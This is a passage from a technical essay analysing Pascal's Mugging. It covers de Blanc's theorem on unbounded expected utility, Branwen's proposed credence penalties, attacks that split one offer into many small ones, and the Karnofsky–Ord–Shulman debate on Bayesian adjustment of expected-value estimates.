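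The same discussion contains a formal definition of vulnerability to the mugging. It uses a series of messages from the mugger that differ only in one number, n. The victim is vulnerable if, for every amount u, some n makes probability times utility greater than u. This matches the condition in the general result, that the value of an offer has no upper limit. Because the rest of the message stays fixed, the definition covers only a mugger who names bigger numbers, not one who brings better evidence.

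This definition requires only that, for any given u, the offer's value rise above u at some n. The commenter who gave it wrongly wrote that it was equivalent to the value tending to infinity as n grows, and that otherwise there is a maximum to what the mugger can offer. A value that tends to infinity must eventually rise above any given u and stay there for every larger n. In the example with powers of ten, the offer is worth 100 units at 10¹⁸ and 1,000 units at 10¹⁹, but almost nothing at any number in between, so its value has no maximum even though it doesn't tend to infinity. A victim who checked only whether the value tends to infinity would wrongly conclude that he was safe.

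Another proposal, the "Anti-Mugging Axiom", requires that, for each state of knowledge, probability times utility has an upper limit over all possible events. But the victim needs one limit that covers every promise the mugger could make. The axiom allows a different limit after each promise, because each promise changes the victim's state of knowledge. After a promise of 1,000 days, the limit might be a tiny fraction of a day, and after a promise of 10¹⁸ days it might be 100 days. Each limit is finite, but the limits can grow without bound as the promises grow.

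### A prior that cannot meet the ceiling

Peter de Blanc, who had discussed the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved that some natural ways of assigning probabilities rule out any such limit. His 2007 theorem covered a single input to an unknown environment, and *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended it to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. The agent gives some probability to every environment that a program can simulate, and a program can compute a positive lower bound for each probability. The agent's utility depends only on what it perceives, and a program can find perceptions guaranteed to be worth more than any chosen amount. Under these assumptions, every policy has infinite or undefined expected utility, whatever the agent has seen so far. The proof uses the largest number that any of the first n programs can output, which exceeds any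 given computable function of n for infinitely many n. For infinitely many environments, this number therefore exceeds one divided by the environment's probability, and each of them adds at least 1 to the expected utility. A small change to the argument shows that these contributions are also unbounded. An unbounded utility function escapes the theorem only if no program can find such perceptions. De Blanc's example is a utility equal to the length of the shortest program that generates everything the agent perceives. Its expected value is finite if, for instance, the probability of the i-th program in a list is proportional to 1/2ⁱ, because the utility grows only about as fast as the logarithm of i.

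### Baumann's reply

Baumann replied to Bostrom in the same issue of *Analysis*. Baumann argued that Pascal's credence should depend on how much the mugger promises, so Pascal should not have named a probability first. In Baumann's second number game, Pascal in effect named 10¹⁶, and the mugger answered with 10¹⁸.

If Pascal goes second, he can always keep his wallet, because whatever N the mugger names, he can reply with a credence below w/N and refuse. But he could do the same to an honest friend who offered to repay a small loan with interest. A number picked to win the game is not a judgement about whether the other person will pay. Baumann's games show why it is a mistake to commit to one figure in advance, but not what Pascal should believe once he has heard the promise.

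In particular, they don't specify how fast his credence should fall. Suppose that Pascal takes Baumann's advice, waits for the mugger to name N, and applies a credence of 10⁻¹⁶/√N. His credence in a promise of 10¹⁸ days is 10⁻²⁵, so the offer is worth a ten-millionth of a day and he refuses it. The mugger then offers 10³³ days. Pascal's credence drops to about 3 × 10⁻³³, but the offer is now worth about three days, and he should hand over the wallet. With a credence of 10⁻¹⁶/N, he would have valued both offers at 10⁻¹⁶ of a day.

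## 2009 to 2010: slower, exact and faster decline compared

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* dates from December 2009, and Branwen took the argument further in 2010. He sorts credence functions into three classes by how fast credence falls as the promised payoff, N, grows. Under a slower penalty, credence shrinks more slowly than the promise grows, so the value of an offer, N × p(N), rises without limit. Under an exactly proportional penalty, p(N) = c/N for some constant c, so the value stays at c. Branwen thinks this is the right rate, and a credence of 10⁻¹⁶/N follows it. Under a faster penalty, credence shrinks faster than the promise grows, and the value falls towards zero.

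Branwen writes that no other classes exist, which is nearly right. The earlier credence of 100/(N + 1,000) fits none of them, because an offer's value keeps rising but never reaches 100 units. But for large N, that credence is practically the same as 100/N.

Branwen begins his case for exact proportion by claiming that no agent can get these probabilities right, because a mugger could be a machine running any program, and no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do. He therefore asks which mistakes do the least damage. If an agent's credence falls more slowly than the promised payoff grows, a mugger can exploit the agent by raising his promise. Branwen argues that an agent whose credence falls faster can be exploited too, by a mugger who splits a large promise into many small ones. He thinks exact proportion protects against both strategies, and that a victim who starts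 out too trusting will learn from broken promises. He is right about slower penalties, but his arguments about splitting and learning have serious gaps.

### The constant that 1/N leaves

If p(N) = c/N, the value of an offer is

N × c/N = c.

N cancels out, so the mugger gains nothing by raising it. The victim pays if c is greater than the price and refuses otherwise. The table shows the credences of two such victims.

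| Claimed payoff N | Credence if c = 0.5 | Credence if c = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻¹⁶ |

If the price is one unit, the victim with c = 0.5 always refuses, because he values every offer at half a unit, while the victim with c = 100 values every offer at 100 units and always pays. The second victim's formula only works for promises of at least 100 units, because below that his credence would exceed 1. Bostrom's Pascal gave up his wallet when he had a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ in a promise of 10¹⁸ days, so the offer was worth 100 days to him in expectation. If his credence had followed 100/N, a promise of 1,000 days would have had the same expected value.

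The mugger can still change the price, charging the trusting victim almost 100 units and the sceptical one 0.4. Exact proportion therefore caps the value of an offer, but the victim needs some other reason to think the cap is below the price. Branwen accepts this and admits that a bad constant could make exact proportion worse than the alternatives. He compares rewards with the price, so a victim with a constant of 0.9 refuses every mugging and one with a constant of 1.1 accepts every mugging.

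He also found it strange to expect the same amount from every deal. A victim who gives one chance in a quadrillion to a promise of 10 quadrillion, and one in 100 quadrillion to a promise of 1,000 quadrillion, expects 10 from each, so he wouldn't pay a penny to exchange the smaller promise for the larger. Branwen wondered whether credence should fall at some other rate for ordinary sums, and in exact proportion to the promise only when it is in the millions or exceeds the total wealth of the earth. A late switch would still cap expected value, but the cap could be high. If credence is 1 in 1,000 for every promise up to a million units and 1,000/N after that, every promise above a million is worth 1,000 units.

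Branwen's argument against a minimum probability for every offer also wrongly assumes that infinitely many non-zero chances cannot have a sensible total. If the chance that the mugger promises N dollars and pays is 1/2,000 for N = 1, 1/4,000 for N = 2, and so on, halving each time, the total is 1/1,000. As he says, no one can pick a whole number at random with equal chances for all of them, but the chances don't have to be equal.

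The mistake would also count against his own proposal. The values of p(N) don't need a finite sum, but if they did, c/N would fail that requirement, while a faster penalty such as 1/N² would meet it.

### The mugger's best reply to a faster penalty

Against a faster penalty, the mugger does better with a smaller promise, and the best choice depends on how the credence falls.

Suppose that p(N) = A/N² for some constant A. The expected value of an offer is then A/N, which falls as N grows. If A is 20 and nobody will listen to a promise of less than 10 units, the mugger should promise exactly 10. The victim's credence is then 1 in 5 and the offer is worth 2 units, twice the value of a wallet worth 1 unit. A promise of 20 units is worth exactly as much as the wallet, and any larger promise is worth less.

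Now suppose that p(N) = A × e^(−N/L), where L sets the size of promise at which credence starts to drop steeply. For N well below L, credence is almost constant at A, so larger promises are better. For N well above L, credence collapses. Raising N by 1 per cent raises the payoff by 1 per cent and lowers credence by about N/L per cent. The mugger therefore gains by raising N until it reaches L, and loses by going further. At N = L, the offer is worth

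L × A × e⁻¹ = AL/e.

With A = 0.001 and L = 10,000, this is 10/e, or about 3.7 units.

| Claimed payoff N | Value if p(N) = 20/N² | Value if p(N) = 0.001 × e^(−N/10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 1.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 3.68 |
| 50,000 | 0.0004 | 0.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴¹ |

The victim in the last column gives every promise at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being kept, and a promise of a million units essentially no chance, but he would still hand over his wallet for any promise between about 1,120 and 35,770 units. Branwen claims that with a faster penalty, anyone who rejects a small mugging will also reject a larger one. That is true of 20/N², but this victim rejects 1,000 units and accepts 2,000.

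General suspicion helps here, as it does with exact proportion. If the victim divides every credence by four, the peak drops to about 0.92 units and no single promise is worth his wallet. A faster penalty thus has the same weakness as c/N, since it bounds expected value without guaranteeing that the bound is low. But the mugger has to find the right promise to exploit a faster penalty, whereas any promise will do with c/N.

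### Splitting one offer into many

Branwen's objection to faster penalties grew out of an objection to ignoring small probabilities. Suppose a friend treats any probability of 1/20 or less as zero. You offer him a bet on a twenty-sided die in which you pay him a penny if it lands on 1 to 19 and he pays you a fortune if it lands on 20. He thinks he can't lose, so he accepts every roll. But ten rolls have a 40 per cent chance of ruining him, and he would refuse all ten if you offered them as a single bet. Branwen concludes that a good rule should not give different answers when someone relabels the same stakes.

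Branwen then imagines a mugger who asks for a penny instead of $20 and says he will ask 1,999 more times. Each penny buys a smaller promise, which the victim finds more believable. If credence falls faster than the promised payoff grows, the victim may pay all 2,000 pennies after refusing to pay $20 for the same total reward. In another version, the mugger divides one rejected promise into a billion small ones. Branwen argues that lowering credence in exact proportion to the payoff avoids this problem, because "the expected utilities sum the same no matter how they are divvied up".

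To check this, take an offer of N at price w and cut it into k offers, each promising N/k at price w/k. The total payoff and the total price are unchanged. The total value of the offers is

k × (N/k) × p(N/k) = N × p(N/k).

Suppose the mugger splits a promise of N into k offers of N/k each. If credence is constant, the offers are together worth N × p, the same as the single promise. If p(N) = c/N, each offer is worth c, so together they are worth kc. If p(N) = A/N², the total is k² × A/N. These totals hold even if the mugger would keep either all of his promises or none, because expected values add whether or not the outcomes are independent.

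In the next table, one unit is $20, the total promise is 10 million units, and the victim starts with a credence of 5 × 10⁻⁸ in all three cases. With these values, c is 0.5 and A is 5 million.

| | One payment of $20 | 20 payments of $1 | 2,000 payments of a penny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff promised each time | 10,000,000 | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Total value, constant credence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total value, c/N | 0.5 | 10 | 1,000 |
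| Total value, A/N² | 0.5 | 200 | 2,000,000 |

Reducing credence in exact proportion to the payoff fails Branwen's own test. The victim with c = 0.5 refuses to pay $20 for 10 million units, then pays a penny for 5,000 units because he values that promise at half a unit, or $10. A faster penalty makes the problem worse. Under the exponential penalty from earlier, one promise of a million units is worth almost nothing, but the same million split into a hundred promises of 10,000 is worth 368 units in total.

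Only constant credence is unaffected by splitting, because the total stays the same for every k only if p(N/k) equals p(N). But constant credence is also the easiest to exploit with a larger promise, so no credence function that depends only on the size of a single promise can pass both of Branwen's tests.

If the mugger can set his price as low as he likes, he doesn't need a carefully chosen split. He can pick any promise to which the victim gives positive credence, charge half of what the offer is worth to the victim, and repeat the offer as often as he wants.

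Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a short dialogue in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). A stranger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 lives for $5. The victim's credence in the offer is exactly 1/3↑↑↑3, so he expects the $5 to save one life. He knows of charities that do better, so he asks if the stranger would save 1/500 as many lives for a penny. The stranger agrees. The victim's credence in this smaller offer is 500/3↑↑↑3, so he again expects to save one life, and he pays the penny. If he made this deal 500 times, he would spend the original $5 and expect to save 500 lives.

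To prevent this, Yudkowsky proposed a second penalty for promises that take longer to describe. Describing a division by 500 takes about nine extra bits, which would cut credence by a factor of 512 and roughly cancel the gain from splitting. But a round number such as a billion can have a much shorter description than its size suggests, so the second penalty may be too small if the stranger divides by a billion instead.

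A minimum price would offer some protection. If nobody can ask for less than a penny, a victim who values every offer at a penny or less will always refuse. With $20 as one unit, that means keeping c at or below 0.0005. Branwen considers a similar fix for faster penalties, in which someone who would pay a penny for a promised dollar, because he gives it a 2 per cent chance, lowers that chance to less than 1 per cent. Branwen objects that the mugger could then ask for a fraction of a penny, and this objection applies equally to exact proportion.

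### Two repairs and their costs

Exact proportion can resist splitting if credence depends on something other than the size of one promise, such as the payoff per unit of price. Let p = b × w/N for a fixed number b. An offer is then worth b × w, and k offers at a price of w/k each are also worth b × w in total, for any k. Branwen's constants of 0.9 and 1.1 make most sense on this reading, since he compares them with a threshold of 1 whatever the price. If that is what he meant, his claim about splitting is correct.

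The drawback is that the victim trusts the mugger more when the mugger asks for more. With b = 0.9, the victim's credence in a promise of 1,000 units is 0.0009 if the price is one unit, 0.09 if it is 100 units and 0.9 if it is 1,000. This seems backwards, because a fraud has more reason to lie when he stands to gain more. A discount also cannot make an offer attractive. The victim would refuse to pay a billionth of a penny for a million units, and he would give no credence to the promise of a free gift.

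A victim whose credence is 100/N will never give up 100 units or more for one promise, but a victim with b = 1.1 has no such limit. He would give up the 20,000 happy days he has left if the mugger promised him enough in return. The value of an offer is bounded for any particular demand, but it rises with the size of the demand.

The other repair makes credence depend on the total the mugger has promised. If his promises add up to S units, the victim gives each one a credence of c/S. Suppose the mugger announces that he will ask for 2,000 pennies and promise 5,000 units for each. Then S is 10 million, so with c = 0.5 each promise has a credence of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and is worth half a penny. The victim refuses, just as he would refuse to pay $20 for all 10 million units at once.

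If the mugger doesn't announce his plan, the victim can only count the promises he has heard so far. The first penny buys a promise worth $10 to him, the second a promise worth $5, and the hundredth a promise worth 10 cents. The thousandth promise is worth exactly the penny it costs, so he stops there, having paid $9.99. That is just under the $10 at which he values all the promises together, and it seems a reasonable limit on his losses.

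However, a mugger can get around this limit by making each promise ten times as large as the last. He promises 1,000 units, then 10,000, then 100,000, and charges $8 each time. The latest promise makes up more than nine-tenths of the total, so the victim values it at more than $9 and pays. After ten rounds the victim has paid $80 but values all ten promises together at only $10, because each new promise lowers his credence in the earlier ones. To prevent this, he has to limit his total payments to the same mugger. That means taking past payments into account, whereas someone maximising expected value would normally ignore money they can't get back.

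The victim must also decide whose promises to add together. If he keeps a separate total for every stranger, 2,000 strangers can each sell him one promise for a penny. If he keeps one total for everybody, a single absurd promise makes him disbelieve everyone he meets afterwards. For example, if a stranger promised him 10¹⁸ units yesterday, he would give a credence of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ to a neighbour's promise today to return a small favour. Keeping a total for each group of connected strangers would be more sensible, but he would then have to judge who is working together.

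### What a broken promise teaches

Branwen doesn't think the starting value of the constant c matters much, because the victim will learn. If c starts at 1.1 times the price, each broken promise lowers it until it equals the price, and then the victim stops paying. Branwen concludes that the victim's losses are finite, with a limit that depends on the starting value of c.

A broken promise can greatly reduce the tiny part of the victim's credence that favours the mugger, and c depends only on that part. His view of the world as a whole barely changes, because someone with a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ was already almost certain that the mugger would fail. How far that part falls depends on why the victim gave the promise any credence.

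Branwen is right in the case of a single mugger who promises 10¹⁸ units to a victim with c = 100. The victim thinks that a fraud never delivers and that a real magician keeps 19 promises in 20, so a broken promise is only a twentieth as likely from a magician as from a fraud. By Bayes' rule, each broken promise divides the odds that this man is a magician by 20. The constant drops from 100 to 5 after one failure and to 0.25 after two. Even if the mugger charges nearly the full expected value each time, he gets only about 105 units before the victim stops paying. If real magicians never fail, the victim stops paying after one broken promise.

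The argument still assumes that the victim sees a failure before he pays again. Bostrom's mugger promises to deliver tomorrow, so he could make a thousand offers tonight before the victim sees any of them fail. If a mugger promised to deliver in a hundred years, no victim would see him fail in time to learn from it.

Failures by unrelated muggers are less informative. Suppose the victim believes that a very small proportion of strangers can deliver 10¹⁸ units, and that his evidence for this is as strong as if he had already met 10¹⁶ such strangers and one had paid. After n more failures, his credence is

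1/(10¹⁶ + n).

It takes 10¹⁶ failures to halve his credence. For c to fall from 100 to 1, his credence must drop to 10⁻¹⁸, which takes about 10¹⁸ failures. At one wallet per failure, he would lose roughly as much in total as a single mugger promised him.

If he instead suspects that either half of all such strangers can deliver or none can, each failure halves his credence that half of them can. He therefore learns quickly, even though the strangers have never met.

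| What the victim believes about a promise of 10¹⁸ units | Failures before c falls from 100 to 1 or less |
|---|---|
| He faces one mugger, and real magicians keep 19 promises in 20 | 2 |
| Either half of all such strangers can deliver or none can | 7 |
| About one stranger in 10¹⁶ can deliver, as if from a long record | about 10¹⁸ |
| One stranger's failure reveals nothing about the next | no number is enough |

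When the victim's credence rests on a long record, the limit on his losses depends on the promised payoff, N, as well as on c. A victim who starts with a credence of c/N needs N × (1 − 1/c) failures to bring it down to 1/N. Even if c is only 1.1, that is an eleventh of N, or about 9 × 10¹⁶ failures for a promise of 10¹⁸ units.

The next stranger can also cancel the effect of earlier failures by promising more. For a promise of 10³⁰ units, a victim with c = 100 starts as if he had met 10²⁸ strangers and one had paid. Adding 10¹⁸ failures to that record changes almost nothing, so the new promise again has an expected value of nearly 100 units. If successive unrelated muggers keep raising their promises, his losses have no limit.

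Failures can even raise credence. Branwen describes a perverse god who sends out a fixed number of muggers, exactly one of whom will deliver. If there are 10¹⁶ of them and half have already failed, each of the others is twice as likely as before to be the real one. He thinks this is a weak objection, because for every story in which the odds improve there is another in which they get worse. That may be true, but the stories would have to balance almost exactly to leave credence unchanged, and he gives no reason to expect that they do.

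Learning also does little to prevent splitting. Branwen points out that if a victim with a faster penalty halves his credences after a round of broken promises, the mugger can then ask for half as much each time. This also works against a victim whose credence is c/N. Halving c halves the value of each offer, but the mugger can restore the total value by splitting the same total price into twice as many payments.

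A constant below the price creates the opposite problem. A victim with c = 0.9 who is asked for one unit never pays, so he never finds out whether the mugger would have delivered. Branwen says that the victim can learn to raise his constant as well as lower it, but an honest mugger would have to convince this victim with evidence before he paid.

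## 2009 to 2011: what rate of decline Bayesian reasoning supplies

The promise is evidence, because honest people and liars differ in what they promise. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, therefore fixes p(N) once the victim decides how likely he was to hear a true promise of N and how likely he was to hear a false one. If p(N) then fell fast enough, he would have a reason for his penalty other than wanting to keep his wallet. He needs such a reason because the penalty otherwise looks ad hoc. Hiller and Hasan's mugger makes this complaint when Pascal switches to a faster penalty mid-conversation, and Pascal admits that he has no other basis for the new function.

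### True promises and false promises

Before the stranger speaks, let r(N) be the victim's probability that the stranger will promise N and deliver it, and let f(N) be the probability that he will promise N and not deliver. Once the victim hears the promise, these are the only two possibilities left, so

p(N) = r(N) / (r(N) + f(N)).

The odds that a promise of N is true are r(N) to f(N). If the price is one unit, the victim can refuse only if p(N), the probability that the promise is true, is at most 1/N. Refusing therefore requires a false promise of N to be at least N − 1 times as likely as a true one.

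For credence to fall as the promise grows, r(N) must fall faster than f(N), however small r(N) is. Suppose that f(N) is 0.6/N² and r(N) is a millionth of that. The chance of a true promise of a billion units is then 6 × 10⁻²⁵, and the chance of a false one is 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. The victim's credence after hearing the promise is therefore about one in a million, which gives the offer an expected value of 1,000 units. Credence would be the same for a promise of ten units, because both chances fall as 1/N².

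| Chance of a true promise falls as | Chance of a false promise falls as | Credence p(N) for large N | Value of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/N² | 1/N³ | rises towards 1 | grows as N |
| 1/N² | 1/N² | constant | grows as N |
| 1/N² | 1/N^1.5 | falls as 1/√N | grows as √N |
| 1/N³ | 1/N² | falls as 1/N | constant |
| 1/N⁴ | 1/N² | falls as 1/N² | falls as 1/N |

For ordinary sums of money, the odds that a promise is honest should fall as the sum grows, because an honest person can promise only what he has, while a liar can name any sum. If a thousand times as many people can afford to pay 1,000 livres as can afford to pay a million, and liars name the two sums equally often, the odds fall in exact inverse proportion to the sum, N. This reasoning doesn't apply to Bostrom's mugger, because he claims magic powers.

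The rules of probability don't by themselves force credence in a promise to fall as the promised payoff grows. Before any promise is heard, the chances that the stranger will deliver exactly 1 unit, exactly 2 units and so on can't add up to more than 1, so if they fall steadily they must fall faster than 1/N. Hearing a promise of N raises the chance of receiving N by a factor of at most one divided by the probability of hearing that promise. If one stranger in a hundred promises 10¹⁸ units, for example, this factor is at most 100. But the probabilities of hearing the various promises can't add up to more than 1 either, so they also shrink as N grows. The factor therefore has no upper limit and can cancel the whole decline.

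Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013) gives an example in which a small prior does protect the donor. A charity's return is 0 with a probability of 0.4999, 1 with a probability of 0.5, and 100 with a probability of 0.0001. An analysis gives the correct return half the time and otherwise gives one of the three at random. If it gives 100, the donor should raise the probability of that return by a factor of about four, to 1 in 2,500, which raises his expected return only from 0.51 to 0.54.

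The example works because the analysis has only three possible answers, so it wrongly gives 100 one time in six when the return is really 0 or 1. If we replaced 100 with a million and kept everything else the same, the expected return would be about 400. A prior of 1/N² for a top return of N would prevent this, but only if false reports of N stayed as common as before. If a liar can name any whole number, false reports can't be that common for every N, because the liar can't name each number one time in six.

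The formula for p(N) also shows what the prior must be like if offers are to have a ceiling. If no single offer is worth more than K units, the average over everything the stranger might promise can't be worth more than K either. Each possible promise of N contributes N × r(N) to that average, so

1 × r(1) + 2 × r(2) + 3 × r(3) + … ≤ K.

A ceiling on single offers therefore requires a prior with a finite mean, but a finite mean isn't sufficient. If r(N) and f(N) both fall as 1/N³, the mean is finite but credence stays constant as N grows.

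### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to derive a discount from ordinary Bayesian updating in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was arguing against donors who multiply several guesses together and take the result at face value. Assuming that such an estimate is 99.99 per cent likely to be wrong doesn't help against a mugger, because a ten-thousandth of the claimed value still grows with the claim. Karnofsky wanted the discount to depend on how rough the estimate is and how far it lies from ordinary experience.

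His first illustration was BeerAdvocate, a website that rated each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. A beer with one five-star review scored about 3.78, and a beer with a hundred of them scored about 4.88. The less evidence there is, the closer the rating stays to the average.

For charities and muggers, Karnofsky used normal distributions, the familiar bell-shaped curves. Each has a mean and a standard deviation, which measures its spread, and the square of the standard deviation is the variance. The victim's prior for the value of his possible actions has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone then tells him that an action is worth X, and this estimate has a random error with variance s². Dario Amodei, who did the mathematics for the post, found that the adjusted value is the average of the two means, each weighted by one divided by its variance:

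(0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = X / (1 + s²).

Karnofsky supposed that the mugger's figure, X, is so rough that the right answer could easily be 0 or 2X, so he set the standard deviation of the error to X. This makes the adjusted value X/(1 + X²), which peaks at 0.5 when X = 1 and is just under 1/X for large X. If the standard deviation is fixed instead, the adjusted value is a fixed fraction of X and grows without limit.

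| Claimed value X | Adjusted value, error of X | Adjusted value, error of √X | Adjusted value, error of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0099 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.91 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | just under 1 | 9,901 |

The size of the error matters because it determines how strongly a claim of X favors a true value of X over a true value of 0. If the error's standard deviation is always X, zero is one standard deviation from the claim, so hearing X is about 1.65 times as likely if the action is worth X as it is if the action is worth nothing, whether X is 1 or a billion. The prior density at X, relative to the density at 0, falls as e^(−X²/2). At X = 10 this ratio is already about 10⁻²², so a factor of 1.65 makes no practical difference.

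With a fixed error of 10, the factor is 1.65 for a claim of 10 but about 5 × 10²¹ for a claim of 100, so a larger claim counts as stronger evidence. That makes sense for a set of scales, which would hardly ever read 100 units too high if its usual error were 10. But a stranger can say whatever he likes, so Karnofsky was right to let the error grow.

It is less clear how fast the error should grow with the claimed value, X. In November 2011, Karnofsky defended using an error equal to X in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. Commenting on that post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that the error should increase with the claim but doubted that it should increase so quickly, and suggested X/2 or √X. Karnofsky replied that the error has to grow in proportion to X if the chance that the right answer is zero or less is to be the same for every claim. With an error of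 X this chance is about 16 per cent, and he thought it reasonable to hold it constant for back-of-the-envelope estimates.

Halving the error moves the peak to X = 2, where the adjusted value is 1. With an error of √X, the adjusted value is X/(1 + X), which keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it, so the largest claims remain the most attractive. If the error grows more slowly, for example as the cube root of X, the adjusted value has no ceiling. Karnofsky's linear rule is therefore stricter than a victim needs just to keep the adjusted value bounded. Karnofsky also suggested that anyone whose adjusted value always rises with the claim seems to be vulnerable to the mugging. The square-root rule is a counterexample when the price is at least one unit, because the adjusted value never reaches 1 and the victim would refuse to pay.

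Another commenter, Ron Noble, objected that a symmetrical error of X has the strange consequence that the better a charity appears to be, the more probability one must give to its being the worst ever. Taken alone, an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 leaves about a 2 per cent chance that the action does at least 1,000 units of harm. Karnofsky answered that he found the results intuitive, since he would worry more about someone who threatened to kill an animal than about someone who threatened an astronomical number of people. He presented the model as an illustration of his views, not a proof of them, so its agreement with his intuition about muggers can't count as independent support for the penalty.

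Like other faster penalties, this one does not protect the victim from modest claims. If the price is 0.3 units, he should accept any claim between a third of a unit and 3 units. Independent support makes larger claims worth accepting too. If K independent estimates all equal X, each with an error of X, their average has an error of X/√K and the adjusted value peaks at √K/2. The adjusted value can therefore reach 5 units with 100 such estimates, but it would take 4 million to reach 1,000 units.

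### How thin the prior's tail must be

Most critics attacked the normal prior. The researcher Carl Shulman noted in a comment on the November GiveWell post that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charities in rich ones. A normal distribution gives a result more than four standard deviations above the mean a probability of one in tens of thousands, and a result more than seven above it one in hundreds of billions. A charity a hundred times as good as one at the 90th percentile would be about 128 standard deviations out. Its prior probability would have more than 3,500 zeros after the decimal point, so someone who held this prior would think the success of smallpox vaccination more likely to be a hoax than real.

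Karnofsky agreed that nobody should hold a normal prior over the number of lives saved. He proposed a log-normal prior instead, in which the logarithm of the value has a normal distribution, and said the same analysis would apply to the logarithms. This is only partly right because, as Kaas explains, the victim needs the expected value itself. Converting the expected logarithm back into ordinary units underestimates the expected value, because large values count for more in it than in the expected logarithm.

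The correction weakens Karnofsky's result but does not overturn it. Suppose the logarithm of the value has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the error in the logarithm of a claim is as large as the logarithm itself. The adjusted value then peaks at about 2.25 units, for a claim of about 5, and falls towards the prior's mean of 1.65 as claims grow. This fits the calculations of Guy Srinivasan, a commenter on the August post, who found it very hard to get large adjusted values when the error was large. But if claims of every size are usually right to within a factor of ten, the adjusted value is about 1,100 units for a claim of 10¹⁸ and about 88,000 for a claim of 10³⁰.

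Shulman thought that even a log-normal prior would have absurd consequences. If humanity has a long and prosperous future, some past efforts to prevent extinction, such as tracking large asteroids, did enormous good. A prior that practically rules out effects that large therefore also practically rules out such a future. He did not think anyone could learn by reasoning alone that humanity is almost certainly doomed. Karnofsky replied that all models fail in some cases, and that no critic had offered a better one with different implications.

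He thought the crucial question was whether the prior probability of having an impact of X or more falls faster than X rises. If it does, he expected his main conclusions to hold for any reasonable prior, though he said he had not proved this. We can check his expectation in the simple case where no action is worth less than zero and the error is always X. A claim of X fits every true value from 0 to 2X at least 0.61 times as well as it fits X itself, so the adjusted value is at least 0.61 times what those values contribute to the prior's mean. If that mean is infinite, both the contribution and the adjusted value grow without limit as X grows. If the mean is finite, the adjusted value eventually approaches it, because a huge claim barely changes the relative probabilities of ordinary values.

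Karnofsky's test is therefore nearly right, but the prior must have a finite mean. This condition is slightly stricter, and a prior with a tail of 1/(N ln N) fails it.

Passing the test doesn't settle how large the penalty should be. In a post that had funding from MIRI, a charity concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, Kaas considers charities whose prior probability of saving at least X lives per million dollars falls as 1/X^1.5, starting from 1 at X = 10. One charity in 1,000 then saves at least 1,000 lives, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Multiplying each number of lives by its probability gives 1 and 0.1, so evidence that favours the larger claim ten times as strongly makes up the difference. The closer the decline is to 1/X, the less extra evidence the larger claim needs.

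Kaas adds that people overcome tiny priors all the time. A traveller who meets an acquaintance abroad may start from odds of billions to one against its being that person, and soon become almost certain that it is. The traveller can be so confident because hardly any stranger would look and talk exactly like the acquaintance, so f is far smaller than r. A promise of a huge payoff is much weaker evidence, because many strangers can say a large number.

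Ord rejected the model for a different reason. He agreed that people should adjust estimates towards their priors, but said that the right distribution in the mugger's case is not log-normal. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the August post, *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, argued more specifically that a mugging has practically only two outcomes, since the victim gets either nothing or all of X, and that there is no reason to expect half of X or twice X. Karnofsky answered Ord that the distribution was a reasonable approximation and that most of his argument didn't depend on it. For an all-or-nothing promise, though, the victim again has to say how the ratio between r(N) and f(N) behaves.

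### Doubt about the penalty

A steep penalty protects the victim only if he is sure of it, as the earlier mixture of 1/N² and 1/√N showed. If he gives one chance in a million to the view that credence should never fall below 10⁻¹⁶, he is left with a credence of at least

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 10⁻²²

in every promise. A promise of 10²³ units is then worth at least 10 units.

Kaas applied this to Robin Hanson's idea that a person should doubt that they can affect vast numbers of others. That idea rests on a theory of how people should reason about their own place among all observers, and philosophers disagree about such theories. If the victim treats his doubt about the theory as an ordinary probability, the mugging works again. Kaas also thought that a person can't justify a prior by the sensible decisions it leads to, since a probability has to come from some model of the world.

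The victim could reply that hearing the promise should lower his confidence in the view with the floor. The drop would have to grow in proportion to N, as when Pascal doubts a generous magician. But the two views disagree about whether strangers keep large promises, not about how often they make them, so hearing such a promise gives the victim no obvious reason to shift his confidence that far.

Another reply resembles Branwen's argument against a minimum probability. The chances of receiving exactly 1 unit, exactly 2 units and so on can't all be at least 10⁻²², because they would then add up to more than 1.

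That is true of the prior, but not of p(N), which is conditional on the promise. The reply also does not exclude a prior that falls too slowly. Under the rules of probability, a steadily falling prior must decline faster than 1/N, but it must decline faster than 1/N² to have a finite mean. A prior that falls as 1/N^1.5 therefore obeys the rules of probability but has an infinite mean, and giving it a weight of one in a million does not make the mean finite. If these are the victim's probabilities for true promises, the value of his offers has no upper bound, by the earlier inequality.

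### An unknown rate of decline

The average can fall too slowly even if every view in it has a very thin tail. Suppose the victim thinks the chance of receiving N units or more is e^(−λN), where λ is a fixed rate of decline. The expected payoff is then 1/λ. If λ is 0.5, the expected payoff is 2 units, and the chance of receiving a million or more is about 1 in 10²¹⁷⁰⁰⁰.

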